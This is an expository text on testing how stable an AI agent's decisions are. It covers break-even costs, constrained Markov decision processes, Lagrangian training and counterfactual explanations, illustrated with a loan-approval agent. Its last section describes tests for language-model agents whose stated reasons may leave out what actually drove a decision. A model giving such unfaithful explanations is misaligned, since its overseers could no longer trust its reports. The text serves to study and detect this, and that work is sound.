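Finding where a language model's choice changes takes more care than solving an equation. The treatment estimates change in proportion to each result, so once a rival has overtaken the best treatment, a larger change in the same direction can't restore the original order. A language model might switch to escalating at a stated cost of 6 and back to acting at 8, so the tester has to try values across the whole range, with several runs at each.

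Solving the formula gives the cost at which the agent *should* switch, which may differ from the cost at which it does switch when rerun. The models in Moon's study largely ignored stated thresholds. An agent that similarly ignored stated costs would never switch, so its choice would look extremely robust. A lender therefore needs a written model of the decision even if the agent doesn't use one.

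For any kind of system, people can judge how plausible a change in an assumption is, although they may have less evidence. Medical researchers can use studies of how much bias particular trial flaws usually cause, but a lender deploying a new agent may have only its own records of past errors and costs.

### Decisions with later consequences

The calculation becomes harder when an action affects what happens next. Suppose applicants can appeal, and each appeal sends the case back to the agent, which handles it the same way at the same cost. If a share a of its own decisions comes back each time, the total expected cost of acting is

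0.88 × (1 + a + a² + …) = 0.88/(1 − a).

If a share b of escalated decisions comes back, the total loss from escalating is 1/(1 − b). With b = 0.1, acting has the lower loss when a is below about 0.21.

To include all four assumptions, the lender can replace 0.88 with R(1 − p) and multiply out the fractions. Acting is then cheaper when

R(1 − p)(1 − b) < 1 − a.

Chan and Maaz show that a similar step works for any Markov reward process, which is a Markov decision process with its policy already fixed. The total discounted reward is always one polynomial (a sum of products of the assumptions) divided by another that is always positive, so the claim that one option beats another becomes a polynomial inequality. They solve it with cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the possible values of the assumptions into cells. No polynomial changes sign within a cell, so the same option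 is better throughout it. The cells where the inequality holds make up the exact region where the first option is better.

Chan and Maaz show with synthetic data that a grid of test values can miss parts of a curved boundary. When they re-analysed a published study, they found that the treatment was cost-effective over a wider range of values than the original analysis had shown. The method's main limits are that the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions and that someone has to specify the options to compare. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 1,024 possible policies, and the method doesn't search through them for the best one.

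For large models, derivatives take less computation. A derivative gives the rate at which the expected total changes as one transition probability changes. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) computes them for models with over a million states. In its small example, a vehicle follows a fixed route over several types of terrain and may slip on each. The expected journey was 25.51 steps with slipping probabilities estimated from samples and 21.62 with the true probabilities.

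| Terrain | Samples | Estimated chance of slipping | True chance | Extra steps per unit rise in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 16.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 22.96 |

Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it. Terrain 4 has the largest derivative, but its estimate was off by only 0.03, which accounts for roughly 0.7 steps. The estimate for terrain 1 was off by 0.25, or roughly 4 steps. In practice nobody knows the true values, so Badings and colleagues also calculate how much one more sample would be expected to lower an upper bound on the journey time. The answer is 2.74 steps for terrain 1 and 0.07 for terrain 4. The assumption with the largest derivative is therefore not always the one most in need of checking. (Whether a sample is worth its cost is a question about the value of information.)

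### A sensitive value with a stable choice

These derivatives measure how much the expected total changes, which can be very different from how easily the choice changes. Suppose storing an application adds 5 to the cost of both acting and escalating, so that acting costs 5.88 in total and escalating costs 6. Each unit added to the storage cost raises both totals by one unit, but the storage cost has no break-even value because it doesn't affect the difference between them.

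The appeal rate has a similar effect if it is the same for both actions. Raising it from 10% to 50% increases the total cost of acting from 0.98 to 1.76 and the total cost of escalating from 1.11 to 2.00. The total cost of acting remains 12% lower at any shared rate.

The reverse also happens. If R rises from 4.5 to 4.6, the lowest expected cost barely changes, from 0.99 to 1.00, but the best action switches from acting to escalating. A report that listed only the effect on expected cost would make the change in R look unimportant.

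To study the choice, the analyst needs the derivative of the *difference* between the two actions. Acting's lead shrinks by 0.22 for each unit added to R, so a lead of 0.12 disappears when R rises by 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55, to the same break-even value of 4.55.

### Assumptions that nobody has listed

The main limit of threshold analysis is that it tests only the assumptions someone has written down. The lender's table of break-even values has four rows, so it leaves out any other assumption, however important. Varying the Tempe car's braking limit and the length of its delay would not have revealed the missing goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

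Analysts can test for one kind of omission directly. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, estimate the effect of an unlikely event that a model leaves out. They became interested in the problem through transport planning, where planners often have no historical data on rare events and ignore them. If P is the model's set of transition probabilities and Q describes what happens when the event occurs, they replace P with

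(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where ε is the small probability of the event. The best achievable value then changes by about ε times a derivative that they show how to compute. If the change is minor, the planner can reasonably leave the event out. If it is large, the planner should consider extending the model and collecting data.

Suppose that automatically approving a loan carries a small chance ε of a fraud that costs 60, and that a human reviewer would always catch it. The expected cost of acting rises from 0.88 to 0.88(1 − ε) + 60ε, which reaches 1 when ε is about 0.002, so fraud in about one approval in 490 is enough to change the choice. A computer failure that costs 60 whichever action the agent takes would never change the choice.

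Kern and colleagues consider two cases, one in which the strategy stays fixed after the change and one in which the planner chooses the best strategy again. If the fraud has a 1% chance, the expected cost is 1.47 for an agent that keeps acting and 1 for an agent that switches to escalating. The derivative at ε = 0 predicts 1.47 in both cases because it describes only the action that is best in the original model. It shows that the omitted event is expensive, but the lender still has to calculate the break-even probability to find where the best action changes.

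This method still requires someone to think of the event. A lender can find some of the missing assumptions by questioning every simplification in the derivation of its rule, including values set to zero. For example, the loan rule sets the cost of a correct approval at 0 and has no term for a reviewer who takes two weeks to reply. The people who handle escalated cases can also help identify missing assumptions, especially when they overrule the agent for reasons that aren't in the rule.

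Outcomes can also reveal that something is missing. Loans approved at p = 0.78 should cost 0.88 on average. If 1,000 of them cost an average of 1.10, the difference is more than four standard errors. At least one assumption is then probably wrong, but the average doesn't show which one. This check can miss rare events. If a fraud affects one approval in 500, there is still about a 14% chance that 1,000 approvals contain no cases of it.

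The lender can also add a single unknown cost to acting, to represent everything the model omits. Its break-even value is 0.12 per loan, so the lender can ask whether the omissions could plausibly add up to that much. Phillippo and colleagues use the same idea when they calculate how far a trial's result can move before the choice changes, without assuming any particular cause. Their calculation covers even errors nobody has thought of, as long as those errors affect the choice through that result.

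A catch-all cost doesn't help if the missing item is an action. Suppose the agent could ask the applicant for a payslip at a cost of 0.20, and the payslip would always raise the agent's chance of being right to 0.95. Asking before acting would cost 0.20 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.40, less than half the cost of acting immediately. The lender would never find this option by comparing only acting and escalating, however carefully it varied the numbers.

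## How constraints affect the stability of a choice

The loan agent's break-even values come from comparing the costs of two actions. A limit can rule out an action that scores much better than any other action, so a small measurement error can change the choice even when the scores are far apart.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two plans, and its operator forbids any plan with more than a 1% risk of serious failure.

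| Plan | Value | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9% |
| B | 7 | 0.5% |

The agent chooses A, which leads by 3. By the 2e rule, the agent could misjudge each value by almost 1.5 and still choose A. But if A's risk is really 1.1%, it exceeds the cap, and the agent has to choose B even though neither value has changed.

### Checking the slack as well as the gap

Plan A's slack, its distance from violating the cap, is 0.1 percentage points. A tester has to check both the slack and the action gap (A's lead of 3), because the slack protects the choice only against errors in risk, and the action gap only against errors in value.

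In this example, the slack is by far the weaker of the two protections. If 9 out of 1,000 trials of plan A failed, the 95% confidence interval for its risk runs from about 0.4% to 1.7%. The operator would need about 34,000 trials with the same failure rate for the interval to exclude 1%.

The plans that the cap rules out need checking too. Suppose a third plan is worth 15 and has an estimated risk of 1.05%. The agent ignores it, but if the estimate is at least 0.05 percentage points too high, the third plan is the right choice.

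Overestimating A's risk also has different consequences from underestimating it. An agent that wrongly puts the risk at 1.1% chooses B and loses 3. An agent that wrongly puts it at 0.9% chooses A and breaks the cap, and the scores don't measure how bad that is.

### Mixing the two plans

Now suppose that A's risk really is 1.1%, and the operator lets the agent choose at random, as long as the average risk stays within 1%. If the agent chooses A with probability x, the cap requires

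1.1x + 0.5(1 − x) ≤ 1, which rearranges to x ≤ 5/6.

Choosing A five times out of six gives an average value of 9.5, compared with 7 for always choosing B.

The cap is now a binding constraint, so the best choice uses all the risk the cap allows. Loosening it would let the agent choose A more often. A constraint's shadow price is the rise in the best achievable value per unit of loosening, for small changes. Here it is 3/0.6 = 5 per percentage point, because replacing B with A adds 3 to the value and 0.6 percentage points to the risk. Raising the cap to 1.02% would therefore increase the best achievable value by 0.1.

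| | A at 0.9% | A at 1.1%, no mixing | A at 1.1%, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | A | B | A five times in six |
| Value | 10 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Slack | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0 |
| Shadow price | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Would removing the cap change the choice? | No | Yes | Yes |

A shadow price of zero doesn't show that a limit is harmless. In the first column the price is zero, but a small error in A's risk would change the choice. In the second, the cap is the only reason the agent chooses B, yet the price is zero because a slightly looser cap would still forbid A.

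Mixing removes the jump. As A's risk rises past 1%, the agent gradually chooses A less often, and the best value falls to 9.94 at a risk of 1.01% and 9.5 at 1.1%. Without mixing, the value drops from 10 to 7 as soon as the risk passes 1%.

However, the cap now holds only on average. If each decision affects different people, five-sixths of them face a risk of 1.1%. The agent also treats identical cases differently, and two runs disagree 28% of the time. Mixing may suit a limit on total spending, but it doesn't suit one meant to protect each person.

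### Limits on a whole policy

A constrained Markov decision process, as defined earlier, puts its limits on the expected total cost of a policy, so it allows this kind of averaging. The usual way to solve one is to add the slack to the objective with a weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ × (d − C(π)),

where V is the value of policy π, C is its cost, d is the limit and λ is at least zero. For each λ, the solver finds the policy with the highest L. It then looks for the λ that makes this highest value as low as possible.

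With A at 1.1%, the two plans give these results:

| λ | L for plan A | L for plan B | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The lowest figure in the last column is 9.5, which equals the value of the best mix, and the λ that produces it is the shadow price. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the two values match if rewards are bounded and the problem is strictly feasible, meaning that some policy stays strictly within every limit.

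Strict feasibility also limits how much value a tighter limit can remove. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, prove a bound for average reward per step. With a single limit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take the best policy under the tightened limit, and the λ that goes with it. This policy's Lagrangian equals its value, so it can't exceed the highest possible reward.
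2. The same policy has the highest Lagrangian of all. It therefore does at least as well as a safe policy that stays below the tightened limit by some margin, whose Lagrangian is at least the lowest reward plus λ × margin.
3. So λ is at most the range of rewards divided by the margin, and

loss in value ≤ tightening × (range of rewards / margin).

Suppose the operator tightens the cap from 1% to 0.8%. Always choosing B keeps the risk 0.3 percentage points below the new cap, and the rewards range from 7 to 10, so the loss is at most 0.2 × 3/0.3 = 2. The actual loss is 1, because the agent can now choose A only half the time. If B's risk were 0.75%, the margin would be 0.05 points and the bound 12, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 3. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that multipliers in constrained problems can be unbounded in general,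 and relies on strict feasibility to rule this out.

A shadow price can also mislead when the limit changes a lot. At 5 per point, loosening the cap from 1% to 1.3% should raise the value to 11, but the value stops rising at 10, when the agent always chooses A. The estimate is never too low, because each further loosening is worth no more than the one before. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use such upper bounds to check whether a problem is worth solving again under new conditions. If the agent's present policy already earns nearly as much as the bound allows, there is little reason to do so.

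Changes in where the agent starts matter more under a constraint. The best action in a state can then depend on how often other states occur, which it doesn't without a constraint, because all the states share a budget. Suppose some cases allow only one plan, with a risk of 0.8%. If these make up at least a third of all cases, the agent can choose A in all the others. If they stop occurring, it can choose A only five times in six.

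### A stable value with an unstable policy

A bound on the loss in value doesn't limit how much the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose plan D is worth 9.00 with a risk of 0.99%, and plan E is worth 9.02 with a risk of 1.01%. Raising the cap on risk from 0.99% to 1.01% switches the agent from always choosing D to always choosing E, but raises the value by only 0.02. The plans could be completely different, such as giving one drug or another.

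A small change in value can also make the best policy change abruptly, as in problems without limits. If the agent mixes A and B for a value of 9.50, and a plan C with a risk of exactly 1% rises in value from 9.49 to 9.51, the best policy switches to always choosing C.

Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, warn that a policy very close to an optimal one can be worse than a distant policy with the same cost. With one limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that when the limit moves slightly, the agent only needs to adjust that one probability. For A and B, this is enough for any cap between 0.5% and 1.1%. For D and E, it is enough only between 0.99% and 1.01%, so the same change in the cap moves the probability 30 times as far. The theorem also assumes that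 the agent knows its costs and transition probabilities exactly, which a learning agent doesn't.

### Why training can oscillate around a limit

A learning agent usually has to find λ by trial and error. After each round, the training program raises λ if the agent's cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (cost − limit)).

With a step of 1, a round of plan A raises λ by 0.1 and a round of plan B lowers it by 0.5. The agent prefers A when λ is below 5 and B when it is above 5, so it settles into about five rounds of A for each round of B. Over time this is exactly the right mix. But at any one moment the policy is either to always choose A or to always choose B, so an operator who deploys the latest version gets an agent that either breaks the cap or gives up value unnecessarily.

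Taking the best λ at every round would make this worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a fixed policy, the best λ jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost estimate is exact. If the maximum is 10, the agent would alternate between A and B and never reach the right mix.

The method replaces the jump with a smooth response, which can start to penalise risk before the average cost exceeds the limit. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera, it earned more than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within the limit. But it guarantees the true constrained optimum only if the designer sets one parameter using the optimal λ, which is unknown at the start.

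Limits that apply in every state are even harder to enforce. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using a neural network to give each state its own multiplier, and warns that the network can amplify these oscillations.

### Hard limits and penalties

Instead of setting a cap, the designer can subtract a penalty of w for each percentage point of risk. With A's risk at 0.9%, the scores are 10 − 0.9w for A and 7 − 0.5w for B. They are equal at w = 7.5, so the agent chooses A below that weight and B above it.

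A choice can still flip under a penalty, but the action gap shows how close the flip is. At w = 6, A leads by 0.6 when its risk is 0.9%, and the lead shrinks steadily to zero as the risk rises to 1%. Under the cap, the choice flips at the same risk, but A's lead in value stays at 3 until then.

The penalty leads to the same choice as the cap only for these two plans. At w = 6, a plan worth 40 with a risk of 3% scores 22 and beats both of them, because a large enough value can make up for any risk. The cap, by contrast, would reject a plan worth 1,000 with a risk of 1.01% in favour of one worth 7. The cap's advantage is that the operator knows in advance that the agent won't choose any plan with an estimated risk above 1%, whatever the alternatives.

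Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for preferences. One reason is accountability, since raising a cap from 1% to 2% is a visible change of policy, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. After such a change in weight, a language model that should never give unsafe responses might give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without anyone having stated that trade-off.

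Another reason is that there may be no penalty weight that gives the right answer. With A at 1.1%, the agent always chooses A if the weight is below 5 and always chooses B if it is above 5. At exactly 5, every mix scores the same, so the penalty doesn't pick out the mix that meets the cap.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared the approaches on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights. The 14 smallest gave averages of 54% or less, and the other six gave 75% or more. When they adjusted the multiplier during training, 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid reached the target, with 84% accuracy. The penalty that came closest to the target had 74% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, and that the multiplier method can need extra damping to settle. They also note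 that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though this is true of penalties too.

### What inspecting the limits can reveal

A tester can find the limits that decide a choice most directly by removing them one at a time and rerunning the agent. This reveals when the agent chooses B with plenty of slack only because the cap forbids A. If two limits forbid A, removing either one alone leaves A forbidden, so the tester should also remove limits in pairs.

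Other limits may never affect the choice. Zadorojniy and Shwartz show that removing a limit with slack leaves the optimal policy optimal. But the cap has slack when A's risk is estimated at 0.9%, and an operator who removed it for that reason would lose its protection if the risk turned out to be 1.1%. A limit is safe to ignore only if its slack is much larger than any plausible error in the estimate, in every kind of case the agent will face.

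An inspector should also check how the agent estimates the limited quantity. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a training run in which the estimated cost drifted to about −800, although true costs could only lie between 0 and 100. The agent was subtracting λ times this estimate from its score, so the penalty became a large bonus, and the agent's reward collapsed. Setting a floor of zero on the estimate prevented this. Smaller errors can also make a limit ineffective. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) explains that inaccurate cost estimates can make λ drift, leaving the penalty too weak to keep the agent away from actions with high rewards and high costs.

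Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain, for example when it represents a capacity that varies from day to day. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) treats limits as random quantities and considers both pessimistic and optimistic versions. A simpler precaution is to aim below the stated limit. Singh and colleagues do this in one of their algorithms and use their bound to calculate the most it could worsen the result. In the two-plan example, aiming for 0.8% instead of 1% worsens the result by at most 2.

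Finally, the limits may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the lender keeps its 20% limit on the chance of error in automatic decisions and forbids sending more than 10% of applications to people. If p is below 0.80 for 15% of one day's applications, the agent can't obey both rules. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign of an impossible limit. With a cap of 0.4%, λ would rise in every round even under plan B.

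Limits that leave no slack can also cause problems. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the cost limit from the usual 25 to 0 in a set of simulated robot tasks, and the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. If costs can't be negative, no policy can have a cost below a limit of zero, so strict feasibility fails and the bound on lost value no longer applies.

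The agent has to do something even when no action meets every limit. An agent that is still learning may face this problem even if the limits are achievable, because its estimates can make them look impossible. The algorithms of Singh and colleagues then switch to a policy fixed in advance. For the loan agent, the obvious fallback is to escalate, but that breaks the limit on how many applications people can review. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand which limit the agent should break.

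## Explaining a choice by what would have changed it

Someone who sees only that an agent escalated can't tell whether a limit, a cost or a detail of the case decided it. One way to find out is to look for a counterfactual explanation, which is a realistic situation, as similar as possible to the actual one, in which the agent would have acted differently. For the loan at p = 0.78, one such explanation is that the agent would have escalated if the applicant's credit score had been just over 30 points lower.

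Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trace many of the search methods back to a formula by Wachter and colleagues. It looks for the altered case x′ with the smallest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the output the tester wants, d is the distance from the original case x, and λ sets how much weight the output gets.

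The formula can give a change too small to alter the agent's action. In the loan example, let f be p, let y′ be 0.75, and let d be the change in credit score, where each point moves p by 0.001. With λ = 100,000, the formula gives a drop of 25 points, which leaves p at 0.755, so the agent still acts. A tester therefore has to run the agent on the altered case to check that its action changes, or make the change of action a strict condition.

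### Why the altered case has to be realistic

Unless the changed input has to be realistic, this search finds the same thing as the robustness radius. For an agent that reads images, the smallest disturbance that changes the action may be a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Such a pattern reveals a weakness but doesn't help a person understand what the agent was responding to.

Gajcin and Dusparic also say that a counterfactual should change few features, leave alone those a person can't change, and respect the links between features. For example, an applicant can't gain a master's degree without getting older. A lower income raises the share of income that goes on repayments, so a realistic counterfactual has to change both numbers.

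These requirements only rule candidates out, so the nearest realistic counterfactual is never closer than the nearest change of any kind that would flip the choice. A distant realistic counterfactual therefore doesn't show that the choice is robust.

### Generating an alternative game frame

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for explaining agents that play Atari games. It uses the agent's latent state, the list of 256 numbers that the agent's network computes from the screen just before choosing an action. Many such lists don't correspond to anything in the game, so a second network compresses the latent state into a space where nearby points are more likely to be meaningful.

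If z is the compressed latent state for the original frame, the method looks for a point z* that solves

minimise ‖z* − z‖² subject to the agent preferring action a′ at z*.

In practice, it replaces the strict condition with a term that rewards a higher probability of a′. The steps are:

1. Choose a frame and an action a′ that the agent didn't take.
2. Run the agent on the frame and compress its latent state.
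3. Move the compressed state in small steps that make a′ more probable without going far from the start.
4. Decode the result and read off the agent's new action probabilities.
5. Pass these probabilities, with a short description of the original frame, to a network that draws the new frame.

The drawing network could copy the original frame without using the new probabilities. To prevent this, Olson and colleagues train the description to contain as little information as possible about the agent's action.

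In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but in a generated frame with an enemy missing, it would move right instead. Other generated frames show impossible game states, such as a Seaquest frame with two of the player's submarines, although no frame in the training data contained more than one.

A more basic weakness of the method is that the search changes the action inside the agent's network without ensuring that the agent would take that action if shown the finished frame. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GANterfactual-RL* by feeding the generated frames back to the agents, and most of the frames did not lead to the intended action.

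Their own method treats the task as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Frames in which the agent takes the same action form a category, and a generator learns to move a frame from one category to another. Training rewards frames that look real, that a second network assigns to the new action, and that the generator can translate back into the original. The method needs only a record of frames and actions, not access to the agent's network.

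| Agent | Frames that produce the intended action: Olson and colleagues | Frames that produce the intended action: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, default reward | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 17% | 53% |

Even with the better method, between 30% and 54% of the generated frames are false explanations, because the agent would not have taken the stated action. Some of these failures may come from the test, in which Huber and colleagues gave the agents four copies of each generated frame. The agents normally see four successive frames, which show movement.

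### What people learned from the explanations

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. One agent was normal and the other couldn't see its own ship, but they scored about equally well. Participants guessed once after watching a video of each agent, and again after seeing 20 explanations. Half of the participants saw generated frames, while the others saw the most similar frame in which the agent had acted differently, chosen from 25 million recorded frames.

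| Explanations shown | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated frames | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Nearest real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

With the generated frames, 60% also worked out what the agent couldn't see, which none of them had done from the videos. The nearest real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and participants said they found them confusing. (The paper also states that the real frames helped significantly, which contradicts its own counts.)

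This task was fairly easy in one respect, because participants only had to notice that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's generated frames. Huber and colleagues gave participants a harder task, working out what each of the three Pacman agents in the table above was pursuing. On average, participants identified the right objects for 0.8 of the three agents without explanations, 1.18 with frames from the older method and 1.65 with frames from GANterfactual-RL.

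The size of that improvement is uncertain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations. Some exclusions were for never looking at the explanations, a rule that could only apply to people who were given them. The people left in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more attentive than those in the group without explanations.

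Better understanding also didn't lead to better decisions. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing which of two agents would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an agent that survives longer doesn't necessarily score more. Similarly, a loan officer could understand why an agent approves certain loans and still not know whether the lender should use it.

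### Searching only among reachable situations

More recent methods can avoid impossible situations by searching only those the agent could reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares three versions of one such method, RACCER, with a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to numerical data. The agent moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system, and 38 numbers describe each situation.

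RACCER tries sequences of actions until it reaches a situation in which the agent would choose differently, and it measures distance by the number of actions needed. The basic version and RACCER-Advance search forward from the present, while RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and searches for different actions that could have been taken from there.

| Method | Plausible results | Features changed | Time per explanation |
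|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond |
| RACCER | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

GANterfactual-RL also needed more than half a day of training before it could produce explanations. The perfect plausibility scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test checked only three rules about station capacity and RACCER takes its results from the simulator.

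The explanations are also a lot for a person to take in, since even the basic version of RACCER changes about 12 of the 38 features. Any change of action counted as a success, so a counterfactual could count if it made the agent move six bicycles instead of seven. Gajcin and colleagues didn't test the explanations on users.

### If the agent had had a different objective

All these methods change the situation and keep the agent's objective fixed. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this leaves out many reasons for an agent's behaviour, and they propose also changing its goals, its preferences among objectives, unexpected events and social expectations. In one example, a self-driving taxi takes a detour to collect a second passenger. It would have gone straight to the first passenger's destination if its goal had been to deliver them first. Hearing this would tell the first passenger more than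 hearing which road conditions would have changed the route.

Changing the objective lets a tester question the designer's assumptions. If the agent assumes too low a cost for a wrong approval, changing an applicant's income won't reveal the mistake. The loan rule's break-even value of 4.55 is already an explanation of this kind, because the agent would have escalated if it had put the cost any higher.

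For an agent that learned from rewards, there may be no cost setting to change, so the designer has to train a second agent with a different reward. The two agents may differ for reasons other than the reward, because even continued training on the same reward can change many of an agent's choices. The designer should therefore retrain several agents on the original reward and see how often they disagree. Huber and colleagues also trained two of the three Pacman agents with one algorithm and the third with another, so a difference in behaviour might not come from the reward alone.

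Users may also describe an objective loosely. *TalkToAgent* (2025) generates scenarios to answer questions such as how a more "conservative" agent would have behaved. Someone still has to turn that word into a number, because a conservative loan agent might have a threshold of 0.80 or 0.95, which would lead to different decisions on a loan at p = 0.90.

Deshmukh, Srivatsan R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, change the policy itself. They ask for the smallest change that would bring its average total reward, J, to a chosen target, and minimise

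|J(π) − target| + k × D(π₀, π),

where D measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from those of the original policy π₀. Take a loan agent with a threshold of 0.92 and p spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its average cost per loan is 0.87. To bring this down to 0.80 with the fewest changed decisions, the agent should start acting on loans between about 0.86 and 0.92, which make up 12% of the total. The lender then knows which decisions account for the excess cost.

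In practice, Deshmukh and colleagues replace π₀ with the latest policy after every few updates, because the distance term otherwise keeps the policy from reaching the target. The final policy is then close to its recent predecessors, but it may no longer be the smallest change from the original.

### Importance depends on the size of the change

Instead of describing an alternative situation, an explanation can give each feature a score for how much it influenced the action. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, change one feature by an amount δ and define its importance as

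(change in the action) / δ.

This works well for an action on a continuous scale, such as how much to water a crop. If the agent can only act or escalate, the result depends heavily on δ. In the loan example, a credit score 30 points lower or a monthly income 1,500 dollars lower would make acting no better than escalating. Suppose credit scores span 500 points, incomes span 10,000 dollars, and a switch from acting to escalating counts as a change of 1.

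| Fall in the feature, as a share of its range | Importance of credit score | Importance of income |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 |

Depending on the step, neither feature matters, only the credit score matters, or both matter equally. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a simulated car that has to stop before an obstacle. A larger δ made the car's position important at more moments but lowered the position's highest importance score. They warn against comparing scores from different values of δ.

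Wang and colleagues also offer a score based on the change in the Q-value, which can be above zero even when the action stays the same. In blackjack, adding one point to the player's hand didn't change the decision at most steps, so the hand's total had an action-based importance of zero there, but the Q-value still changed. However, a feature can change every action's Q-value without affecting the choice, like the storage cost in the loan example. In one of their examples, the reward is 100 × S₂ + a × S₁, where a is the action. The best action depends only on S₁, but the Q-value method ranks S₂ as more important.

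Changing one feature at a time can also create impossible situations. The simulated car observes its distance from the start and its distance to the end, which must add up to the length of the road, so neither can change alone. In Wang and colleagues' method, changing the distance from the start also changes the distance to the end. The distance from the start therefore gets a positive score, even though the policy uses only the distance to the end. To use the method, one must know in advance which features affect which others, and Wang and colleagues expect it to work poorly with images.

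### Several explanations for one choice

Even with a fixed measure of distance, one choice can have many equally good counterfactuals, which Gajcin and Dusparic call the Rashomon effect. Besides the two falls above, a 15-point fall in credit score combined with a 750-dollar fall in income also erases the loan agent's lead. An applicant who hears only about the credit score might wrongly conclude that income didn't matter. Some methods for ordinary classifiers are designed to produce a varied set of counterfactuals, but all four methods in the bike-sharing test returned only one explanation per situation.

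An explanation of one decision may also not apply to the next. A 40-point drop in credit score makes the agent escalate the loan at 0.78, but it leaves a loan at 0.90 well above the threshold. If the agent handles a sequence of decisions, it may choose one action because of a later step. Olson and colleagues say their method doesn't attempt to explain such long-term effects.

### Testing the reasons a language model gives

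A language-model agent can write its own explanation, such as "I approved the loan because the applicant's income is stable." A tester can check this claim about what influenced the decision by changing the income and rerunning the agent. The tester should also restore the income and change something the explanation left out, such as the applicant's postcode.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to define a faithful explanation. The researchers change one factor in the prompt, then compare two results: whether the decision changed, and whether the new explanation mentions that factor.

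| Result of changing the factor | Explanation mentions it | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes | Consistent | An influence is missing |
| The action stays the same | The stated reason is doubtful | Consistent |

A single run of this test can mislead because the action may change even when the prompt does not. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness must allow for this randomness. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers worse, so the tester should compare the agent's actions with and without the request.

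A stated reason can also be true even if changing the fact it cites doesn't change the action. At p = 0.99, a lower income might reduce p to 0.90, which matters but doesn't change the action. An agent might also escalate because two records are missing, when one missing record would be enough. The tester then has to remove both reasons at once to see the action change, as with two limits that forbid the same action.

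The tester can instead ask the model which change would have altered its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) checks whether a model's proposed edit flips its prediction and how close the edited text stays to the original. If the loan agent answers that it would have escalated with a credit score 100 points lower, it is correct but greatly overstates how far the score has to fall.

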